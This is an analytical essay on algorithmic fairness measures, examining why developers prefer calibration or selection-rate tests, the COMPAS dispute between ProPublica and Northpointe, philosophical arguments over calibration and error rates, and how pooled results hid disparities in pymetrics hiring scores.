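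The same paper shows that ordinary training leads to violations of the rival measures when base rates differ. A score with a small excess error must then violate demographic parity. Unless the outcome is perfectly predictable, the score must also give different averages to people with the same outcome in different groups. Better training makes these violations harder to avoid. Liu and colleagues conclude that we should be satisfied with calibration as a fairness criterion only where we are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning.

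A lender usually already meets the measure that suits its profit, and meeting any other requires a deliberate and often costly change. This fits the interest argument, but a lender can meet calibration without any strategy, so a published calibration chart is little evidence of motive. Stronger evidence would be a lender's refusal to change its score after someone has shown that the change would cost little.

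### Liability, reputation and convenience

Fear of lawsuits can push a developer toward a different measure than profit would. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if no one intended to discriminate. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe how such an employment case proceeds. The plaintiff must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

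A discrimination suit against an employer with equal selection rates may fail at the plaintiff's first step. The employer also saves money, because proving that a hiring test predicts performance is complex and expensive, and the 1978 federal guidelines required no such proof where a test had no adverse impact. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers of hiring tools often test for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Firms present this as a good-faith effort to prevent discrimination, but Raghavan and Kim think it may also be a way to avoid litigation.

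Similar legal pressure could change which measure the lender prefers. With the better model of group B, it earns 24 under predictive parity and 18 with an impact ratio of 0.8. If the lower ratio under predictive parity would expose it to more than 6 in expected legal costs, the lender would do better with the ratio of 0.8. It would reach that ratio by approving fewer people in group A, and 18 people who would have repaid would be denied loans.

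The interest argument therefore does not always predict that a developer will choose calibration. This is a strength if one can identify the larger incentive before seeing the developer's choice. Otherwise it is a weakness, because some interest will fit almost any choice.

Liability can also discourage developers from using a measure. Equalized odds usually requires a separate threshold for each group, and Raghavan and Kim report that employment developers avoid methods that use demographic data directly, for fear that this would itself count as discrimination. The pressure also varies with enforcement. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, describes the federal executive branch's position as "in flux". If developers care about selection rates mainly because of enforcement, their interest should fade when enforcement weakens.

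A favourable measure can also help companies sell products or resist legislation. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) observes that hiring-software vendors use passed bias audits as a selling point because they give clients peace of mind. In *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg (2022) draws on the historian Rodrigo Ochigame's account of the 1970s, when credit-scoring companies appealed to statistical objectivity to prevent legislation that would have banned their scores. When civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurance pricing, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a technical and apolitical matter. The debate then shifted from whether insurers should sort people by risk at all to whether their predictions were accurate. Weinberg's survey shows that this tactic is older than machine learning, but not how common it is, because she deliberately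 collected critiques of fairness research.

People choose some measures because they are convenient, without intending the choice to benefit anyone. *I think this is fair* (2025) notes that AI experts often choose group measures that are easy to implement and common in compliance work, such as demographic parity. Calibration is just as convenient for a modeller. The easiest measure depends on the person's job. Convenience is an interest only in the weak sense that the alternatives take time and money.

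### Deciding what to count

A developer that accepts somebody else's measure may still control the numbers that go into it, most clearly by choosing the target the model is trained to predict. An employer cannot observe which applicants will be good employees, so the developer may train a model to find people who resemble current employees. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) argues that complaints that fairness reduces accuracy raise the question of whose accuracy is at stake. A change that makes the model worse at finding people like the current employees may make it better at finding good ones. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, calls the general trade-off "a convenient theory" for those who want to resist fairness measures.

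He is right about proxies, but he goes too far in claiming that measures such as equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy because they incorporate it. Error rates can be equal but high, and a developer can equalize them by making predictions less accurate for one group. When the target is what the deployer cares about, as repayment is for a lender, satisfying the measure can also cause the deployer a real loss.

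The developer may also decide which people to count together. Stoyanovich's slides include the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 35 per cent of female applicants (1,512 of 4,321) and 44 per cent of male applicants (3,715 of 8,442), an impact ratio just under 0.8. But women had applied to the more competitive departments, and the disparity shrank or reversed within departments. A university that wanted to defend itself would report each department separately, which would have been justified in this case.

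Pooling can also hide a disparity. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. Together they have a ratio of 1, because the employer hires 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women.

The result of the four-fifths test also depends on where the cutoff is set. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 per cent. The first fails the test with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with 0.81 despite a gap of 17 percentage points. A developer whose software only screens out the weakest applicants can therefore pass easily. If the employer then works down a ranked list, the unequal scores may still decide who gets the job.

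### Whether measuring fairness is a distraction

In a later essay, published in a 2026 collection, Narayanan says he now thinks that debates about which measure a system should meet draw attention away from whether it works and whether anyone should use it. Even if reporters had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates, he suggests, courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that was hard to understand or challenge.

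His other main example is hiring software. As far as he knows, vendors have never allowed independent audits of whether their machine-learning tools predict job performance, although they readily advertise audits for bias. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that analyses video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Bias audits can miss this kind of failure. A tool that picked applicants at random could pass one, because random selection satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

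Narayanan argues that firms co-opted talk of fairness because they found it much less threatening than demands for systemic reform. They renamed it AI ethics or responsible AI and reduced it to vague principles that they could satisfy with technical adjustments. If so, firms' interests shaped the debate before anyone chose between calibration and equalized odds, because firms had already gained by limiting the debate to that choice.

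The evidence for this is uneven. Vendors plainly got good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products worked. It is much harder to show that deeper reform would have happened otherwise, and Narayanan concedes that researchers can hardly test the claim. He also credits the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener, but adds that these required public scrutiny or legal pressure.

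He does not want to abandon the measures either. He and his textbook co-authors regard unequal error rates as meaningful, but they treat all fairness measures as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, never as constraints to satisfy. As diagnostics, the measures can help with his own objection. A lottery that approves 56 per cent of everyone shows no gap between groups, but someone who looks at the rates themselves will see that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan, which makes the system useless. Raghavan and Kim add that developers have outcome data before release that a court may lack later, so they can run these checks while the model is still easy to change.

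### Rival explanations and five tests

A developer may prefer a convenient measure for reasons other than interest. Someone who sincerely believes that people with the same risk deserve the same decision has a reason to want calibrated scores and a single threshold, even at a loss. A statute or court order may also require the measure. American courts have generally declined to treat the four-fifths rule as the legal test, so legal duty does not explain reliance on it, but a mistaken belief about the law might.

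Missing data on refused applicants may also rule out measures based on error rates. Developers may simply report the measures they were trained to use or those their predecessors reported.

These explanations can overlap with self-interest. The lender could fill the gap in its data by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. If it picked ten at random from the 62 it refuses in group B, about one would repay and nine would default, at a cost of roughly 35. The lender does lack the data, but going without them is also cheaper than collecting them.

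Five questions help to separate the explanations in a particular case.

- Who chose the measure? Interest has most room to act when a developer sets its own test. A measure that a regulator imposed is weaker evidence, unless the developer helped to negotiate it.
- What would other measures have shown? If the system would have passed those too, the developer gained little by its choice.
- What would meeting the other measures have cost, and whom? Here an auditor can look for another model that performs as well with smaller disparities, using a method from *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that allows for missing outcomes. If one exists, the developer can hardly plead business necessity.
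- Did the preference move with the incentives? A developer that drops a measure when a lawsuit ends, or adopts one when a large customer asks for it, is probably not acting on principle. One that keeps its measure after it becomes expensive may be.
- Did a party without the same stake choose the same measure? If a public body with nothing to sell also prefers calibration, interest may be unnecessary as an explanation.

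The last comparison is difficult because few parties to these disputes have no stake. According to Narayanan, algorithmic fairness attracts computer scientists because it gives them a tractable problem, legal scholars because it raises new puzzles under established law, and journalists because it involves disparities that readers immediately recognise as wrong. These are interests too, though usually smaller than a vendor's. Agreement between a developer and a critic who normally opposes the developer is therefore better evidence than the support of an expert who merely appears neutral.

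## COMPAS: a risk score judged fair by its maker and biased by reporters

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial scoring program that American courts, jails and probation departments use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, compared the scores with later arrests in one Florida county and concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, analysed the same data and found no bias. Most of the arithmetic on both sides was correct, but they reached different conclusions because they divided the same errors by different totals.

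### What COMPAS predicts and who buys it

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. They sold it in 2011 to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate. COMPAS is now sold under the name Equivant. The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or staff answer from criminal records. The questions cover such things as friends' drug use, fights at school and whether a parent ever went to prison, but not race. The company keeps the exact formula secret.

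Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, with separate scores for violence and for failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe's guide for practitioners says the general score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

Public agencies buy COMPAS. Broward County, Florida, paid about $22,000 a year for it. The county sheriff's office adopted the scores in 2008 as an alternative to building another jail, hoping they would help judges identify defendants who could safely go home before trial. An official told ProPublica that the county preferred COMPAS to other tools because it was easy to use and produced simple charts. New York State began a pilot in 2001 but published no comprehensive evaluation until 2012, and it did not cover race. Wisconsin used the scores at every stage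 from sentencing to parole.

COMPAS scores can affect how long a defendant is imprisoned. Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man, stole a push lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months. The violence score was a weak basis for such a decision, because in Broward only 20 per cent of the people rated likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

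It is less clear how often the scores matter this much. The judge who handled most of Broward's pretrial releases said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between scores and time in jail before trial, and noted that people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond.

### Two analyses of the same defendants

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that a public records request gave the reporters COMPAS scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. The reporters matched these people to county criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets. They judged that the records of 7,214 people covered a long enough period to apply this measure. They combined medium and high scores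 into one "higher risk" category because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies are more interested in these scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had put 805 in the higher-risk category, a false positive rate of 45 per cent. For white defendants it was 349 of 1,488, or 23 per cent. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48 per cent of those with a new arrest as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants with a new arrest.

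Northpointe replied with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Brennan, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity* (2016), which grouped people by the label they had received. Of 2,174 Black defendants in the higher-risk category, 63 per cent had a new arrest, compared with 59 per cent of 854 white defendants. On this measure the label was, if anything, slightly harsh on white defendants. The parity was only approximate, however, since a low-risk label was wrong for 35 per cent of the Black defendants who received it and 29 per cent of the white ones. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, a summary on the company's website, accuses the reporters of using statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates.

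The base rates in the table are 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The identity that links base rates to error rates gives the false positive rate as the product of the odds of a new arrest, the odds that a higher-risk label is wrong, and the share of reoffenders who receive that label. The first factor is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. The second is 0.85 times as large, because the label was a little more reliable for Black defendants, and the third is 1.38 times as large. The product of these ratios is 1.91, which accounts for the whole gap between the false positive rates of 45 and 23 per cent. If the label had been equally reliable for both groups and the same share of reoffenders in each had received it, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

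If COMPAS had made errors among Black defendants at the same rates as among white defendants, about 70 per cent of Black defendants in the higher-risk category would have been arrested again, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants. A white defendant could then have objected that courts were treating him as dangerous on weaker evidence.

The two ways of counting are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in its reply to Northpointe. It wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45 per cent of higher-risk Black defendants and 23 per cent of higher-risk white defendants. Those figures are actually the percentages of defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher-risk. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants had no new arrest, so the error rate by this count was higher for white defendants.

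ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a related mistake. It uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk label multiplies the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, and the reporters inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But white defendants started from lower odds. The label raised their odds from 0.65 to 1.45, a 59 per cent chance of a new arrest, and raised Black defendants' odds from 1.06 to 1.70, a 63 per cent chance. Neither mistake affects the error rates that ProPublica first reported.

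Northpointe also objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rate, but the ratio between Black and white defendants' rates grew when ProPublica counted only high scores. Black defendants with no new arrest were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to be scored high. Northpointe had a stronger objection to ProPublica's regression, which found Black defendants 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after controlling for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. The regression left out answers about employment, education and other matters that COMPAS also uses. Those answers could account for the remaining difference, so it does not show that race itself affected the score.

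Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a more serious flaw. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within one outcome group, but it does change the predictive values. At the corrected reoffending rate, with the overall error rates unchanged, a higher-risk label would be right about 52 per cent of the time, down from 61. The flaw therefore did more to make Northpointe's product look useful than to support ProPublica's case.

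### What equal error rates would cost

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used the Broward data to estimate what courts would give up by equalizing errors. They studied 3,377 Black and white defendants and looked only at arrests for violent crime. In their model, the benefit of detaining someone with probability p of committing a violent crime is p − c, where c is the social and economic harm of detention, measured in crimes prevented. A court therefore maximizes the total benefit by detaining everyone for whom p is greater than c, whatever their race.

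In Broward, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones. The researchers trained their own risk model without using race, assumed that courts would detain 30 per cent of defendants, and compared three fairness rules against a single threshold.

| Rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
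| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here describes a person whom the single threshold would release. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining one such person means releasing someone more dangerous. With only two groups, equalizing false positive rates would detain additional white defendants and release Black defendants in their place. The rise in violent crime is relative, so if released defendants would commit 100 violent crimes under the single threshold, they would commit about 107 with equal false positive rates.

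The single threshold would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent offence, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white ones, a larger ratio than the one ProPublica complained about.

These estimates depend heavily on the policy the researchers assumed. No Broward judge detained exactly the riskiest 30 per cent, and the judge who decided most cases said he ignored the score. A county could also reduce the harm from false positives without separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for everyone, collecting better data, or replacing jail with community supervision for risky defendants. Given one person who reoffended violently and one who did not, their own model ranked the two correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for COMPAS.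 The 7 per cent is a fair estimate for a court that keeps jail as its only tool and detains the same number of people.

The legal obstacle is harder to avoid. A court that used race-specific thresholds might release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. The researchers expect American judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule.

### Rearrest and reoffending

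All these figures are based on arrests, which reflect policing as well as crime. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, the records understate the risk from white defendants.

The Broward table shows roughly how much this could matter. If white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants, at 51 per cent, police missed about 296 white reoffenders, a fifth of the white defendants with no new arrest. If COMPAS also labelled these people in the same proportions as the rest of that group, the true predictive value of a higher-risk label would be 67 per cent for white defendants, above the 63 per cent for Black defendants. Northpointe's near-parity would then become a modest bias against Black defendants. Under the same assumptions, the false positive rate for white defendants would stay at 23 per cent, so the gap ProPublica reported would be unchanged even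 though the groups' true base rates were equal.

Nobody knows whether police missed that many. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that this is less of a worry for serious crime, and cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matched victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. That is a good defence of the cost estimates, which count only violent crime. It is a much weaker defence of Northpointe's figures on general reoffending, because those include minor offences, such as driving with an expired licence, over which police have far more discretion.

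Selective labels are a separate problem, because the people courts hold longest tend to drop out of the data. Mitchell and colleagues describe a common workaround, which assumes that where courts released nobody of a certain kind, all such people would have reoffended if released. This assumption makes modelling easier but, as they say, is unlikely to hold.

### The coin-flip argument for calibration

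Better data would not settle which measure the two sides should have used. Several philosophers have argued that only one of the two measures is relevant to fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a plainly fair prediction method and then checks which criteria it violates, because a criterion that a perfectly fair method can violate is not necessary for fairness.

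Hedden's example uses coins of varying bias. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it exceeds one half. This method treats no one worse because of their room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden then supposes that the coins land in exactly the proportions their labels imply.

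| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| People predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

These gaps arise because Room B has more people near the borderline, whose outcomes are harder to predict. The impossibility theorems do not explain any of the gaps, because the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria Hedden examines, the method satisfies only calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness, and that calibration may be.

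Hedden's argument only partly supports Northpointe. It rejects predictive parity, the measure named in the title of the company's report, as a requirement of fairness, along with the error rates ProPublica used. It does support the related finding that COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

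Hedden acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and that being in a room doesn't affect how a coin lands, whereas race affects both people's circumstances and the features that a risk score uses. He answers that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. That is logically correct, but equal error rates might still be necessary for fairness in a narrower class of systems, such as those that judge people by data correlated with race.

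*People Are Not Coins* (2022) is a reply to Hedden, which its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every conceivable system, but argues that the coin case differs from most systems in use. Each coin's label states that coin's own chance, whereas COMPAS must infer a defendant's risk from how similar people behaved. Hedden had tried to anticipate this objection with a second version, in which real people with real features go to the two rooms at random. But that version still assumes that each person's score equals his true probability of reoffending, which courts don't know.

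Calibration also permits some obvious injustices. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In both the Black and white groups, 20 per cent of defendants reoffend, and he detains anyone with a risk score above 30 per cent. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores what he knows about white defendants and gives them all a score of 20. The scores are calibrated, but he detains only the Black defendants who score 40. The researchers found no evidence that any organisation had done this deliberately, though carelessness could have a similar effect. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

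Another objection is that an accurate risk score can still be the wrong reason to punish someone. Weinberg reports Green and Hu's argument that even calibrated predictions prolong the effects of past discrimination, because using them punishes Black people for having lived in conditions that lead to crime. Hedden would attribute this unfairness to society or to the court's decision, not to the prediction itself. That seems right as a matter of definition, but the distinction does little to help a defendant who receives an unfair sentence.

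Some philosophers have tried to weaken calibration so that it is compatible with equal error rates (equalized odds). In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which can hold together with equalized odds even in nontrivial cases. This would be of limited help in Broward, because without calibration a judge could no longer read a score of 7 the same way for every defendant.

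### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equality of false positive rates, the measure ProPublica used, does not indicate fairness at all. If he is right, the supposed trade-off between this measure and calibration is not a moral dilemma, because only calibration matters.

The Broward figures show why somemight believe this. Equal false positive rates are a poor definition of fairness because police can bring the rates closer together by arresting harmless people. If police had arrested about 1,640 more Black residents who posed no danger, and COMPAS had correctly rated all of them low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45 to 23 per cent and the disparity would have vanished. Yet no existing defendant's score would have changed, and 1,640 harmless people would have spent time in jail.

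The best reply is that nobody manipulated Broward's figures this way, and that calibration can be manipulated too, as the malicious official shows. The actual error rates matter because, among people who were not rearrested, Black people were almost twice as likely to carry a label that could keep them in jail. This does not prove that the score was unfair to any of them, but it is a reason to ask whether the county should use the label to keep people in jail. Hedden accepts that bad consequences for a disadvantaged group can justify changing or abandoning even a fair algorithm.

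Deborah Hellman, a law professor, defends error rates on different grounds in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does, which requires weighing one kind of mistake against the other. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a court tolerates many wrongful detentions to avoid one wrongful release in one group but not in the other, it may be valuing the two groups' liberty differently.

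In ProPublica's figures, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. COMPAS erred towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants, which is the pattern Hellman finds suspicious.

But a single threshold can produce that pattern without anyone valuing the errors differently. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the method treats every coin alike. In Broward, we don't need to infer the threshold from the errors, because ProPublica applied the same cut-off of 5 to everyone. Hellman anticipates part of this reply by treating an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. Her suspicion is strongest when a decision-maker's standards are hidden. The COMPAS cut-off was public but the formula was not, so the ratio was a good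 reason to demand the formula.

Sharad Goel, one of Corbett-Davies's co-authors, later argued that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and that calibration, though generally desirable, does little to guarantee equitable decisions. In the same talk abstract, in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, he wrote that he would often prefer to treat people of similar risk alike.

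On balance, Northpointe's side had the better test of whether a score means the same thing for everyone, although calibration would have been a sounder choice than predictive parity. ProPublica better described what happened to people once a court used the score. Neither measure covers a complaint like Zilly's, that the score ignored the changes he was making in his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, about how a person fares relative to others, from non-comparative ones. Zilly's was non-comparative, so perfect racial parity would not have answered it.

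### What Northpointe stood to gain

Northpointe's 2009 validation study reported accuracy of 67 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for white men but, according to ProPublica, did not examine racial disparities further. Its customers did not insist on more, which left the company largely free to set its own standard. Researchers at Florida State University, who had no product to sell, assessed the Broward system in 2010 and also checked only whether it was equally accurate across races. The company's early choice of measure may therefore reflect common practice in the field as much as its own interests.

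By 2016, the company clearly stood to gain from judging COMPAS by predictive parity, the comparison on which the tool looked good. COMPAS did badly on the error rates and would also have done badly on demographic parity, since 41 per cent of Black defendants and 65 per cent of white defendants received the favourable low-risk label, an impact ratio of 0.63. The company had not reported predictive parity by race in 2009, and raised it after reporters had published the damaging figures. That timing is consistent both with a firm looking for a favourable statistic and with one that had honestly noticed its critics' neglect of base rates.

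Much of the harm from switching to equal error rates would have fallen on victims of crime and low-risk white defendants. Northpointe's problem would have been commercial, because it would have had to sell courts a label that meant different things for Black and white defendants, with separate cut-offs that a judge might strike down. A public agency with no revenue at stake would also have worried about a legal challenge to the cut-offs.

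According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's study in a decision limiting the use of risk assessments. The company responded to the criticism by defending its measure, and the defence remained on its website under the Equivant name. Its consistency is equally compatible with sincere belief in the measure and with a commercial interest in customers who still wanted a score they could take at face value.

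Support from outsiders is the strongest evidence that interest alone does not explain the preference for calibration. Long and Hedden had nothing to sell to courts, and both gave calibration priority over equal error rates. ProPublica disclosed that one of its funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed a competing risk tool, though nothing suggests that this affected the analysis. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom the reporters consulted, said that a system like COMPAS might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

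Northpointe's response closely fits the argument that interests shape the choice of measure. According to ProPublica, the company dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". Those practitioners are Northpointe's customers, and a vendor will naturally defend the measure its customers find useful.

Defendants need calibration too, so Northpointe's interest in the measure does not make it wrong. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for white defendants and a 45 per cent risk for Black ones, judges who trusted the score would jail Black defendants on exaggerated estimates of their risk, and civil rights groups would demand a calibration check. The company's interest does more to explain what it refused to concede. Northpointe could have defended its scores as equally reliable and still told its customers that nearly half of the Black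 defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk label. That figure would have helped judges decide how much weight to give the label.

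## pymetrics: a hiring test that passed when results were pooled

The hiring-software company pymetrics and its critics used the same measure, the impact ratio, unlike Northpointe and ProPublica, whose opposite conclusions came from using different measures. They disagreed because they grouped the decisions differently. When pymetrics combined the results for all its clients, it found no racial disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Researchers who later looked at each job separately found such disparities in about one job in ten.

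### From games to a recommendation

An employer that uses pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 short games on a website. One involves popping balloons and measures willingness to take risks. Others measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning ability.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company builds its models from the same games. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role play them, and their results serve as examples of people to recommend. Results from random players in the pymetrics database serve as counterexamples. The model learns to tell the two groups apart and scores each applicant from 0 to 1. It recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58 per cent of the applicants for a position. The average position attracts 2,404 applications, so a recruiter will probably never read those from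 applicants the model did not recommend.

A positive prediction here means that an applicant plays the games like the people who already have the job. None of the fairness tests below checks whether she would be good at the job.

### Why hiring vendors chose the four-fifths rule

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reports an April 2019 search of the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic hiring tests. Fifteen mentioned bias, seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance, and three, including pymetrics, named the four-fifths rule. The concrete claims that companies made about their own tests all referred to equal selection rates and this rule.

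Raghavan and his co-authors think the law probably explains this, since equal selection rates protect a vendor's clients from disparate-impact suits and from the cost of validating the test. Software has added another reason by making it easier to look for a less discriminatory alternative, which can win a plaintiff's case. Such alternatives used to be hard to find, but a developer whose model has many features can now look for one by dropping some of them. A vendor that doesn't look may be exposing its clients to lawsuits.

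The law also restricts how a vendor can equalize selection rates. In theory, the most accurate way is to rank applicants within their own racial group and take the same top percentage from each group. The US Employment Service once reported scores this way for its General Aptitude Test Battery. A National Academy of Sciences study supported the practice on the basis of error rates, because minority applicants would otherwise have suffered more false rejections. The Justice Department challenged it in 1986, and Congress banned it in 1991. Vendors such as pymetrics instead remove features that correlate with race or sex until the model passes. This can discard useful information, though pymetrics and its competitor HireVue say the loss of accuracy is small.

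Psychologists who design employment tests judge fairness differently, by whether a test systematically over- or under-predicts a group's performance. Under their professional principles, fairness does not require equal outcomes. Raghavan and colleagues also want vendors to check whether a test ranks the members of one group more accurately than those of another, but they say the legal emphasis on selection rates gives vendors little incentive to do so. Kelly Trindel of pymetrics explained fairness in legal terms, saying that compliance experts consider a hiring procedure fair only if it is free of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

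### An audit with agreed limits

The company paid for an outside audit of its fairness testing, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, and the other four, from Northeastern University, did the auditing. To protect their independence, the auditors had the money paid to the university as a grant before pymetrics saw any findings, and they kept the final say over what they published.

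Pymetrics tests each model for bias before releasing it. The company keeps a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each legally protected group. It runs the new model on these people and compares how often the model recommends members of each group. If the lowest rate is less than 0.8 of the highest, the company retrains or abandons the model. It uses race and sex only for this check, never as inputs to the model.

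The auditors tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data on current employees, as a dishonest client might, and failed every time. But they found that nothing in the code prevented a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading the model. The safeguard against this was a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

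That verdict is limited, because the auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. According to the paper, pymetrics was interested in such combinations but saw a risk of legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations don't recognise. Companies rarely acknowledge so directly that liability limited their choice of fairness measure.

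The auditors also worried that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. A model can pass on 10,000 past players and fail on the applicants for a finance position in one city. The company said it kept testing its models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover that process.

### Pooled and separate results

Bommasani and colleagues obtained results for 4,197,168 real applications, made by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Averaged across positions, the ratio was 0.84, which also passes. The pooled result agrees with an earlier study by the company's own researchers, who had also pooled their results.

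Opposite disparities can cancel out when pooled, as they did for the employer whose two jobs each had an impact ratio of 0.6 but together had a ratio of 1. A vendor that recommends too few Black applicants for a finance job can offset the shortfall by recommending more for a warehouse job. This doesn't help Black applicants for the finance job, because the extra recommendations go to other people.

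Pooling can even hide a disparity that runs the same way in both jobs. Suppose the vendor recommends 40 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants for the finance job, and 80 and 60 per cent for the warehouse job. The impact ratio for each job is 0.75. If 300 of 400 white applicants choose finance and 300 of 400 Black applicants choose the warehouse, the vendor recommends a higher share of Black applicants overall (52.5 per cent) than of white applicants (50 per cent), although Black applicants do worse in each job.

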